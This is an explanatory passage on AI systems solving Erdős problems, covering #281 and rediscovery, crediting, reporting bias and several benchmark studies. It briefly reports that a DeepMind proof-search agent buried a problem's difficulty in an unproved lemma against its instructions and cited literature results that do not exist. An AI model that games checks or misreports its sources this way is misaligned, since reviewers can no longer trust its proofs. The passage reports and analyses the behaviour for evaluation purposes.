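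Some of this is timing, since the correction came within a day or so of the announcement and news sites rarely revisit a short item. The correction matters more than usual because so much rested on Tao's opinion. The Atlantic's *The Edge of Mathematics* says much of the excitement about AI solutions to Erdős problems arose because Tao was judging them. People who cite his approval of #281 should cite the version he settled on.

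### New solution or rediscovery

The case for calling #281 a real solution starts with the fact that, in December 2025, apparently nobody knew whether the answer was yes or no. The two theorems that imply the answer had been in print together since 1966, but a consequence is not a known result until someone draws it, and drawing such consequences is a large part of ordinary mathematics. Specialists and readers of Bloom's site could have found the older argument, yet it took a posted proof to make someone look in the right place. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument also covers cases that the older one does not, such as the version with lower density in the hypothesis.

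A counterargument is that #281 stayed open for 45 years because few people cared about it. Given Rogers' theorem, the proof takes one paragraph. KoishiChan found it within about a day of the announcement, which suggests that any well-read person could have solved the problem in a weekend. Tao's remark about a competent ergodic theorist supports this view, and so does the follow-up work. Kucheriaviy's note on commutative rings began from Tao's blog post, but its subject is Rogers' theorem. The mathematics that #281 is known to have prompted therefore develops the older theorem and not the model's argument.

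These two readings are compatible, because the first is about the state of knowledge and the second is about difficulty. The model did solve an open problem, as Bloom's site uses the word "open". But the second reading is the better guide to how far GPT-5.2 Pro could get beyond human specialists, because no specialist with the right tools is known to have tried #281 and failed.

### Could the model have remembered a proof?

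A more damaging suggestion is that GPT-5.2 Pro recalled the solution from its training data. This could mean several things, and the evidence for and against each is different.

The model is very unlikely to have copied the older proof, because its own argument uses neither of the two theorems and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had written that proof down before KoishiChan did. Both theorems can be found online and may have been in the model's training data, so it probably could have used them to give a shorter proof.

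The training data might instead have contained an ergodic proof of #281 itself, perhaps in lecture notes or a forum post. This is unlikely, because Tao and others searched and nobody has produced such a proof, and the problem attracted enough attention in January that anyone who had written one had good reason to come forward. Only OpenAI could rule it out, by searching the training data.

The model's training data almost certainly included many uses of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, and the competent ergodic theorist Tao described would also have applied it to #281. This is a fair reason not to call the method new, but it doesn't count against saying that the model solved the problem.

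The public transcript is good evidence of Somani's part, since it shows what he typed, but it is poor evidence of where the idea came from, because ChatGPT displays only a summary of a model's reasoning. For example, a participant in a thread on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* read the published reasoning behind a later proof by GPT-5.4 Pro and found a chaotic search with many dead ends, including an attempt to find counterexamples. The function on which the final proof depends never appeared in that reasoning.

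Repeating a result with a different model can also help, within limits. After OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem with internet access switched off. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system carried forward partial results and failed attempts, and it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The model could not have looked up the answer, but whether it could have remembered it depends on when its training data ended. The same question would arise for anyone who now tried to repeat #281.

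### The same tests for six results

"Solved by AI" covers very different kinds of results. The table compares #281 with five other cases on five points: whether the proof is correct, whether it answers the problem Erdős meant, whether an earlier solution existed, what people contributed, and how hard the problem was.

| Problem | Correct? | Intended problem? | Earlier solution? | Human help | Difficulty |
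|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #333 (late 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a 1977 paper | Prompting, as far as is known | Low |
| #728 (January 2026) | Yes, in Lean | A reconstruction of it | None, but a 2014 paper had the method | Feedback after a first attempt | Modest |
| #281 (January 2026) | Yes, by hand and in Lean | Apparently | Implied by two older theorems | One prompt | Within reach of the right specialist |
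| #1051 (early 2026) | Yes, in Lean | Yes | None known | Google DeepMind ran and checked the search | Unclear |
| #1196 (April 2026) | Yes, by specialists and in Lean | Yes | None known | One prompt | Specialists had tried for years |
| Unit distance (May 2026) | Yes, by specialists and in Lean | Yes | None known | OpenAI ran it; mathematicians rewrote the proof | A central problem since 1946 |

**#333** is the clearest case of rediscovery. It asks whether every set A of density 0 has a very thin set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that each member of A is a sum of two members of B. A counting argument shows that the answer is no. A set B with at most ½√N members up to N has at most about N/8 sums, so it works for only a tiny share of the possible sets A, and there are too few such sets B to cover them all. An AI proof appeared at the end of 2025, but Erdős and Donald Newman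 had settled the question in 1977. Unlike with #281, the answer was in a single paper.

**#728** is more like #281 than the table suggests. The problem is how large a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. For example, 3!·2! = 12 divides 4!·1! = 24, where the excess, a + b − n, is 1. The AI proof shows that the excess can lie between any two fixed multiples of log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both well below n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* presents this as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. It also compares the argument with Carl Pomerance's earlier work on how often n + k divides the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that his 2014 methods give similar results.

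The older literature contained the method for #728 and the theorems for #281, but nobody had stated the answer to either. A classification based only on whether an earlier solution exists will separate these two cases, although a specialist could have solved either quickly. The difference is real but small, and #728 has its own weakness, since nobody could have published a solution to the intended problem before the site's users worked out what it was. Still, modified versions of the #728 argument solved #729 and #401, and Tao noticed that the same proof allows a much larger excess than log n.

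**#1051** also comes from Erdős and Graham's 1980 survey. Take whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … that grow doubly exponentially, as 2, 4, 16, 256 do, where each is the square of the one before. The problem is to show that

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

is irrational. For 2, 4, 16, 256, … the terms are 1/2³, 1/2⁶, 1/2¹², and so on. In binary the sum has a 1 in places 3, 6, 12, 24, … and 0 everywhere else, a pattern that never repeats, so the sum is irrational. In general the digits give no such help. The solution came out of Google DeepMind's run through Bloom's list with its Gemini models. The system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later turned the resulting paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, a job at which Aristotle had failed after tens of hours. Since nobody has found an earlier solution, #1051 has a better claim than #281 to the wording Tao first used. But it shares the doubt about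 how many people had ever tried it.

### What #1196 and the unit distance result added

Problem #1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The primes form one, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of such a set is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399, by Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on the question for years and consulted many other experts about it.

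In April 2026 Liam Price, who had worked on #728 with Kevin Barreto, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes him as 23 years old with no advanced training in mathematics. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he supplied only the problem statement. The model produced a proof of the full conjecture in about 80 minutes.

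Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, recast the idea as a random walk:

1. Start at a number n and divide it by a prime power q, chosen with probability Λ(q)/log n. Here Λ, the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the walk divides by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, about 0.44, and by 2 or by 4 with probability about 0.28 each. The probabilities always add up to 1.
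2. Each number on the walk divides the one before it. The walk can therefore meet a primitive set at most once, and the probabilities of meeting the members of the set add up to at most 1.
3. A version of the walk that runs upwards from near x visits each larger number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The sum in the conjecture is then at most 1 plus a small error.

The proof uses only standard ingredients, as does the proof of #281. But specialists had been working on these sums since a 1935 paper by Erdős, and none had started the way this proof does. Nature contrasts the proof with other AI solutions because its strategy surprised specialists. Alexeev and colleagues use the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 (#1217), to shorten Lichtman's own proof that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes (#164), and to settle a revised form of a conjecture by Banks and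 Martin.

Participants in the thread disagreed about whether the model had been lucky. One pointed out that similar random walks introduce extra factors that spoil the bound, so the model had happened on the one variant that worked. Another replied that this variant works for a structural reason, but still suspected some luck. Arb Research then reportedly reproduced the proof in 8 of 10 runs, which makes a single lucky guess unlikely.

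The unit distance problem is even better known. The goal is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and Erdős showed in 1946 that the count for a suitable square grid grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every fixed δ > 0, the count stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

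A group of mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter, somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems. Will Sawin soon made the result explicit by showing that some arrangements of n points have at least a constant times n^1.014114 unit distances. Even this small exponent contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed exponent above 1. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown. Because the disproof had revived interest in the upper bound, Senger released *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), which contains work he had abandoned in 2021.

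All three proofs used ideas that the usual specialists had not been using, which in the unit distance case came from algebraic number theory. For the two later results, able people had seriously tried to find the answer and failed, as Lichtman's 1.399 and eight decades of work on unit distances show. By contrast, #281 has no such record, only a line in a survey and a short web page.

That record also makes an overlooked earlier solution much less likely. People who have spent years on a problem usually know its literature, and several such people examined the later proofs. Problem #281 effectively had no experts, so even the mathematicians who knew it best could be surprised by a 1936 paper. The later proofs also gave mathematicians something to build on immediately.

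#281 is still the more transparent case. Somani used a model that anyone could pay for, and the conversation is public. OpenAI ran the unit distance problem on an internal model, so outsiders can examine that proof far more easily than the process that led to it.

### Who deserves the credit

Some readers objected when Somani wrote that he had solved #281, and as far as the proof goes, they had a fair point. If the prompt was the problem's own wording, any subscriber could have sent it, and the argument doesn't depend on who did.

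But nobody else is known to have found a correct proof of #281 that way, and the answer was no use to anyone until somebody published it. Choosing a problem and bringing the proof to experts in a form they can check is closer to an editor's work than an author's. It has some value, but calling it "solving" hides who had the ideas.

Conventions for crediting these proofs are still unsettled, even within a single document. The abstract of *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* credits an AI system "operated by Kevin Barreto", while the acknowledgements thank Barreto for having "produced the original proofs". On Bloom's site, the entry for #281 described the proof as provided by Somani using ChatGPT. By May 2026 Bloom had credited the model first for #1196, describing it as "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". In a January post quoted by The Atlantic, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credits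 GPT-5.2 Pro with solving "another open Erdős problem" and names no user.

Bloom's later wording is the most accurate, because it credits the model with the proof and the person with the prompt. It also allows people more credit when they contribute more. The paper on #1196 has eight authors, all human, including Price. In the acknowledgements, they state which initial proofs came from autonomous runs of the model and where people supplied the main ideas. They reviewed the final proofs and take responsibility for them, which a model can't do.

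On that principle, the credits for #281 would include more contributors than most reports named. Besides GPT-5.2 Pro and Somani, they would include Tao and whoever made the Lean version, for checking the proof, and KoishiChan, for connecting the two older theorems to the problem.

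## Counting the failed attempts

Somani settled two Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro in about a week, first #397 and then #281. The public conversation about #281 shows only the attempt that worked. If he tried only those two problems, either the model is very strong or he is very good at choosing problems. Two successes would be much less surprising if he tried a hundred.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the distortion that arises when people publish some outcomes more readily than others. On 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) described how it affects reports of AI attempts on open problems. A person or company whose tool makes no progress on a problem has little reason to say so, and if they do, the news is less likely to spread on social media than news of a success.

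Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, a true success rate of 2%. They announce 18 of the successes and 10 of the 980 failures. The public hears of 28 attempts, of which 64% succeeded. If nobody announced failures, the visible rate would be 100%, whatever the true rate was. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

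In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Brown did not say how many. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that the advertised computing cost of about $2,000 left out the failed attempts.

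In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists the number of attempts, the computing used and the amount of human help among facts that often go undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

### A public record of attempts

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had the idea of recording failures as well as successes. He and Mehmet Mars Seven run *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database of language models' attempts to solve open problems. They take Erdős problems from Bloom's site and a companion database that Tao maintains, and other problems from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. Most of the early attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone can contribute an attempt, but only with a leading model, such as Google's Gemini Deep Think or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

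The database records the model's claim and people's judgement of it in separate fields. "Solved" means only that the model's output contained a claimed solution, so DeepSeek's false proof of #281 would count as solved. In the second field, the community gives the attempt one of nine review labels. The examples in this table are illustrations from cases already described, not entries in the database.

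| Label | Meaning | Example that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed it yet | Any new attempt |
| flagged | Not reviewed, but marked for attention | Somani's post on #281, with its doubtful step |
| incorrect | Contains a mistake or invalid reasoning | DeepSeek's proof of #281 |
| technicality | Answers the wording but not the intended problem | A proof of #728 as Erdős literally worded it |
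| trivial | Follows at once from known remarks or standard results | A problem that a comment on its own page already settles |
| partial | Some real progress, but far from a solution | A bound for #1196 slightly below 1.399 |
| plausible | Promising, but incomplete or unverified | GPT-5.4 Pro's argument for #650, before Aristotle filled the gap |
| known | Reproduces a known result or counterexample | The AI proof of #333 |
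| accepted | Verified as correct, with a citation | GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of #1196 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 is hard to classify. "Accepted" fits, since Tao verified it. After KoishiChan's discovery, one could also argue for "known", although the proof doesn't reproduce an earlier one. One could even argue for "trivial", if a result that follows from combining two published theorems counts as immediate. The choice matters because most people would count an accepted proof as a success and a trivial one as something less.

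The database still marked #281 as unresolved soon after Somani's announcement. One reader thought the entry simply needed updating, which is more likely than another reader's conclusion that someone had retracted the result, since nobody had withdrawn the proof. A count taken from the database at that time could therefore have missed recent successes.

### Tao's estimate

Tao recommended the database in his post of 17 January. Drawing on it, he wrote that the true success rate for the Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two". He didn't give the counts behind this figure. He also wrote that over 600 Erdős problems were open, and 1 to 2% of 600 is 6 to 12 solutions. Bloom's site marked roughly 700 as open in January, which would give 7 to 14.

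Tao considered this an impressive number of contributions, but he thought they were overwhelmingly among the easier problems. He saw no sign yet that a problem of median difficulty was within reach.

Tao posted his estimate at 18:41 UTC on 17 January, more than six hours before Somani announced the #281 result on X, and the post doesn't mention the problem. The Decoder reported Tao's praise for the #281 proof and then his estimate, as a warning, in the same short article, so readers could easily think the estimate was a response to #281.

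It is unclear whether Tao had read the proof when he wrote his post. The model probably finished its answer shortly before midnight on the 16th. Tao wrote the post and gave his verdict between then and the announcement, but either could have come first. Either way, one more success among 600 problems changes the success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Tao had also given a similar figure with a different meaning. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he estimated that 1 to 2% of open problems were simple enough for current AI tools to solve with minimal human help. That figure is the share of problems that are solvable this way, whereas a success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and very different sets of problems can produce the same success rate.

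A model with a 1.5% success rate that tries each of 600 problems once would solve about 9. If every attempt on every problem has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts at a problem is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%, so the model would solve more than 300 problems. At the other extreme, if the model always solves the same 9 problems and never any of the rest, 50 attempts at each still give only 9 solutions.

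Tao's remark about the easy end puts January's models closer to the second case. In a later experiment by Arb Research, GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly proved #1196 again in 8 of 10 runs, which also suggests that success depends more on the problem than on luck. But the test used #1196 because the model had already solved it, so it doesn't show how often the model would solve a problem on repeated attempts after failing once.

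At a 2% success rate, Somani would have had a 1 in 2,500 chance of solving two randomly chosen problems with one try at each. He probably tried others, chose easier problems, or both. Problem #281 looked like a good choice by Tao's rule of thumb, because it came from a single survey and had almost no recorded follow-up.

The estimate describes the models of January 2026 and quickly became outdated. In August, Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest, and Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of them as solved, counting solutions found with or without AI.

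### How the same records give different rates

Suppose volunteers give a model 100 open problems and try each one twice. In 150 of the 200 attempts, the model offers no solution. It claims a solution in the other 50, with these results:

- Reviewers accept 3 as correct and new. Two of these are for the same problem, and the third is for a problem on which the first attempt failed.
- They find 4 correct but already known, two for each of two other problems.
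- They find 23 incorrect.
- Nobody has reviewed the remaining 20, which are for 20 other problems.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed solution | 200 attempts | 25% |
| An accepted new proof | 30 reviewed claims | 10% |
| An accepted new or known proof, on either try | 100 problems | 4% |
| An accepted new proof, on either try | 100 problems | 2% |
| An accepted new proof | 200 attempts | 1.5% |
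| An accepted new proof, on the first try | 100 problems | 1% |

The rate per attempt helps someone decide whether to pay for another run. The 10% figure is more relevant to someone asked to read a claimed proof. Predicting how many problems on a list will be solved requires the rate per problem, and multiplying that rate by 600 works only if the problems already tried are typical of the rest. If people start with the problems that look easiest, the rate will drop as they work through the list.

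**Unreviewed claims** leave the most room for error. The 4% in the third row stays the same if all 20 are wrong and rises to 24% if all are right. If they are right as often as the reviewed claims (7 in 30), it rises to about 9%, which is probably too high because reviewers have good reason to look at the most promising proofs first. Tao wrote in August that Bloom's site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for many of them no expert had volunteered to check the argument. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

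Counting rediscoveries as successes can change the total even more. AI tools had helped to settle roughly 100 Erdős problems by early 2026. Most of the solutions were rediscoveries, and at least two were original proofs. Scientific American also describes many cases in between, in which models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. The number of successes could be two or a hundred, depending on which of these are counted.

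Repeated attempts raise the success rate per problem, and so can better prompts, such as those Barreto and Price worded to make a problem look easier. A database of single attempts with plain prompts could therefore underestimate how often a persistent user succeeds with the same model. It could also overestimate this if contributors leave out some of their failures.

A low success rate can still be worthwhile when attempts are quick. If every attempt took 41 minutes, as the one on #281 did, a rate of 1 to 2% would mean one solution for every 34 to 68 hours of computing. Checking is harder to speed up. In the example, someone has to read all 50 claimed proofs to be sure of finding the 3 that are correct and new.

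### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results, this time with the number of problems attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one success, the success rate was about 9.3%.

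*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the details needed for other counts. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it tried. Another 27% of the results settle special cases. About 156 results (42%) have a complete Lean proof, which is 3.9% of the problems tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which problems it covered.

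These figures cannot be compared directly with the 1 to 2% from January, because both the model and the problems had changed. Not all of the new successes were on easy problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI, which is 18% of the list and about twice the overall rate.

Counting the failed attempts also raises the cost per result. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for every result it published. If the failures took as long as the successes, each result took more than 30 hours of computing and cost between $1,000 and $11,000.

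OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't tell how many tries the model needed.

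## Measuring success on whole sets of problems

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and disclosed the number only when it published the results. In a stricter test, researchers fix the list before the first attempt and report the outcome for each problem. Three teams did this with Erdős problems between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the AI systems solved at most a few per cent of the problems, but the three percentages measure different things.

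### The faults Tao named

At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main conference, Tao lectured on what AI had and had not been shown to do in research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his view that the evidence had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". The four faults he named were reporting bias, undisclosed costs, undisclosed human help and contamination. Contamination means that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

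Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. The reader who gave DeepSeek the prompt for #281 made such a comparison, but on only one problem.

Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree. The most extreme case is a model repeating a published solution. A milder case is a model recombining known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 appears to be much closer to the milder case.

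### Gemini and the 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team didn't have enough experts to read 700 proofs, so a part of Aletheia that checks arguments in ordinary language first reduced them to 212. Mathematicians, most working outside their own field, then quickly narrowed these to 27 for specialists to examine closely.

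| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and settling the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong, although all had passed the automatic check. Claude Opus's mistake about DeepSeek's proof of #281 was therefore not unusual for the time.

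Another 50 answers were correct but mathematically pointless, because they solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Often Aletheia used the wrong one of two legitimate meanings of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions explained on Bloom's site. In other cases the site or Erdős had left something out. For #75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial problem as Erdős had printed it in one of his papers, but outside experts then pointed out that the printed version was flawed. A Lean proof would not have exposed these errors if the formal statement had followed the same wording.

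Of the 13 remaining results, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, three were proofs it had produced itself before people discovered older ones, and five seemed to be new. Two of the new results, for #652 and #1051, solved the whole problem, while those for #654, #935 and #1040 each solved one part. The solution to #652 follows immediately from results already in the literature, much as #281 follows from two older theorems.

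The team's experts thought that none of the five new results would be enough for a research paper and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. The team had earlier counted nine new results, but the number fell as they searched the literature and showed the solutions to outside experts. This work took more effort than checking the mathematics.

The study shows less about what Aletheia could not do. People graded only the answers that passed the automatic check, so the other 488 may include correct proofs. A failure in one pass through the list is also weak evidence that a problem is too hard for AI. Problems #281 and #728 were open in December and are not among the 13 results, yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved both within about six weeks.

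Feng and colleagues also classify #281 in two ways. They list it in their text among the AI results that turned out to be redundant with the literature, but include it in their table of autonomous AI results, which is supposed to leave out rediscoveries.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

One of Aletheia's three rediscoveries was #397, the problem about central binomial coefficients that Somani settled a week before #281. Aletheia had found the same counterexample in December. It later emerged that the problem is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both of Somani's problems therefore already had solutions in some form in the literature.

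In such cases, a model may reproduce something it absorbed in training without crediting the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three rediscoveries and saw no sign that it had taken the answer directly from the published solution. But the logs don't record what the model learned in training, and an olympiad question with worked solutions online is likely to be in the training data.

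Old solutions kept turning up for AI results, which seldom happens to human mathematicians. Feng and colleagues think this is because many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. The answer to #1089, for instance, is a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question Erdős had asked. The team even finds it plausible that people had already discovered the results that still look new but never bothered to publish them.

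That explanation fits #397 and #1089 well. It fits #281 less well, because the older proof needed a theorem that specialists had forgotten. It doesn't fit #1196, which specialists had worked on for years.

### DeepMind's search for formal proofs

A second team at Google DeepMind avoided wrong answers like those 137 by accepting only proofs that Lean had checked. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) started from the 353 statements of open Erdős problems that volunteers and staff had by then written in Lean for the company's public library.

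Each search begins with a Lean file with the proof missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch with gaps, and Lean returns an error message wherever a step fails. AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems in Lean, tries to fill the gaps. A cheaper model ranks the sketches so later rounds can build on the more promising ones. The search ends when a complete proof passes or after 3,000 rounds.

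The agent proved or disproved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. One of them, #125, had been open since 1996. It starts with two lists:

- numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1: 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …
- numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1: 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …

The question is whether the sums formed by adding one number from each list have positive lower density. Counting alone doesn't rule this out, because there are roughly N^1.13 pairs up to N, more than enough to reach every number.

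The agent proved that the lower density is 0 by using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number below 243 on the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 on the second is 85, so the sums skip every number from 207 to 242. Powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other repeatedly, and the proof uses this at larger and larger scales to show that the sums thin out.

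Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, because the library lists parts and variants separately. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved (#26, #125, #152 and #846). Bloom's site also marks #741 as solved, though the answer depends on what "density" means. Problems #12 and #138 remain open because the agent settled only two of the three parts of #12 and only a variant of #138.

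The cost was a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this excludes the cost of finding which problems were solvable. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved statement. The true figure is probably higher, because a failed search could run for all 3,000 rounds.

The team later tried a much simpler agent, which just alternates between Gemini and Lean, and it also solved all nine. The team tested this agent only on problems already known to be solvable, so the result doesn't show that it is as good overall. On some of the hardest problems, it cost two to five times as much. Versions with smaller Gemini models solved none.

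The failed attempts show that Lean was needed because a hurried reader could accept two kinds of flawed proof. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the problem, even when the prompt told it not to. In other attempts it marked a lemma as an established result from the literature, but the researchers found that no such result existed.

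### Bloom's 68 problems

Both DeepMind teams took whatever the lists contained, so easy and forgotten problems counted as much as famous ones. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI had Bloom choose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were open in August 2026. A solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it, a standard that none of Aletheia's five new results met. Unlike #281, most of the chosen problems had received a great deal of attention for decades.

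Bloom calls the choice personal and subjective. The list has 68 conjectures but only 65 separate problems, because one problem appears three times and another twice. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and a single new idea might solve several of them.

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a Lean proof or disproof. It had no internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

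GPT-6 Astra's score would have been 3 of 68 without a cost correction. Epoch AI had no official price for the model during the run, so it calculated costs at about half the later rate. When it recalculated them, a disproof of problem #1 came to $405 and no longer counted.

Problem #1 illustrates the level of difficulty. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for every ε > 0 there is such a set whose largest member is at most ε × 2ⁿ.

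Epoch AI then let the same model try again, often with more money and in different configurations. These attempts don't count towards the score.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

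Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the chance of six successes in six tries at #74 would be less than one in a million. So this model's success depended mostly on the problem, as Tao's remark about the easy end had suggested for January's models. Luck and budget still mattered for #548 and #571, where two of the three attempts at each problem failed and the successful one cost more than $300.

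Repeated attempts were also expensive. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Reaching five solutions cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had listed solutions from any source to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results in that release came from a single prompt to a single agent, which is also how Somani worked.

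The 17 solutions are 25% of the list, but that figure combines many attempts by different people with no common budget and isn't any one model's score. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model behind the October results as an internal one that the company was still preparing to release, so outsiders couldn't run it on the 68 problems under Epoch AI's limits.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

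| | Gemini study | Formal proof search | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | Published May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Set | All 700 open problems | 353 Lean statements, including parts and variants | 68 conjectures chosen for difficulty and interest |
| Form of answer | Prose | Lean | Lean |
| Limit | One answer per problem | 3,000 rounds | $300 and 72 hours |
| Solved | 13, of which 5 new | 9 | 2 for the best model, 0 for the others |
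| Rate | 1.9%, or 0.7% for new results | 2.5% | 3%, or 0% |

The rise from 2% to 3% across the last row understates the progress, because the problems became much harder. Aletheia's successes included answers already in print, while GPT-6 Astra's were new theorems on problems that specialists had studied for decades.

Tests on another set show how much the choice of problems matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences, and proved 44, or 9%. *OEIS Open* gave the same 492 to newer models with a limit of $50 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% and GPT-5.5 26%. On a subset of 100 with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were among the models that solved none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per attempt. *OEIS Open* and Bloom's test both required proofs in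 Lean, so formalization alone can't explain the gap.

Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the success rates by an unknown amount, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. Accepting answers in prose can raise the rates, because somebody has to find the wrong answers and may miss some.

The set of open problems also changes as people work on it. Each search removes some of the easiest problems, so the 652 open in August were probably harder on average than the 700 open the previous December. A model that had not improved would have scored lower on the later list.

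The success rate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If one treats the 68 conjectures as a sample of similar problems, 2 successes are compatible with an underlying rate from below 1% to about 10%.

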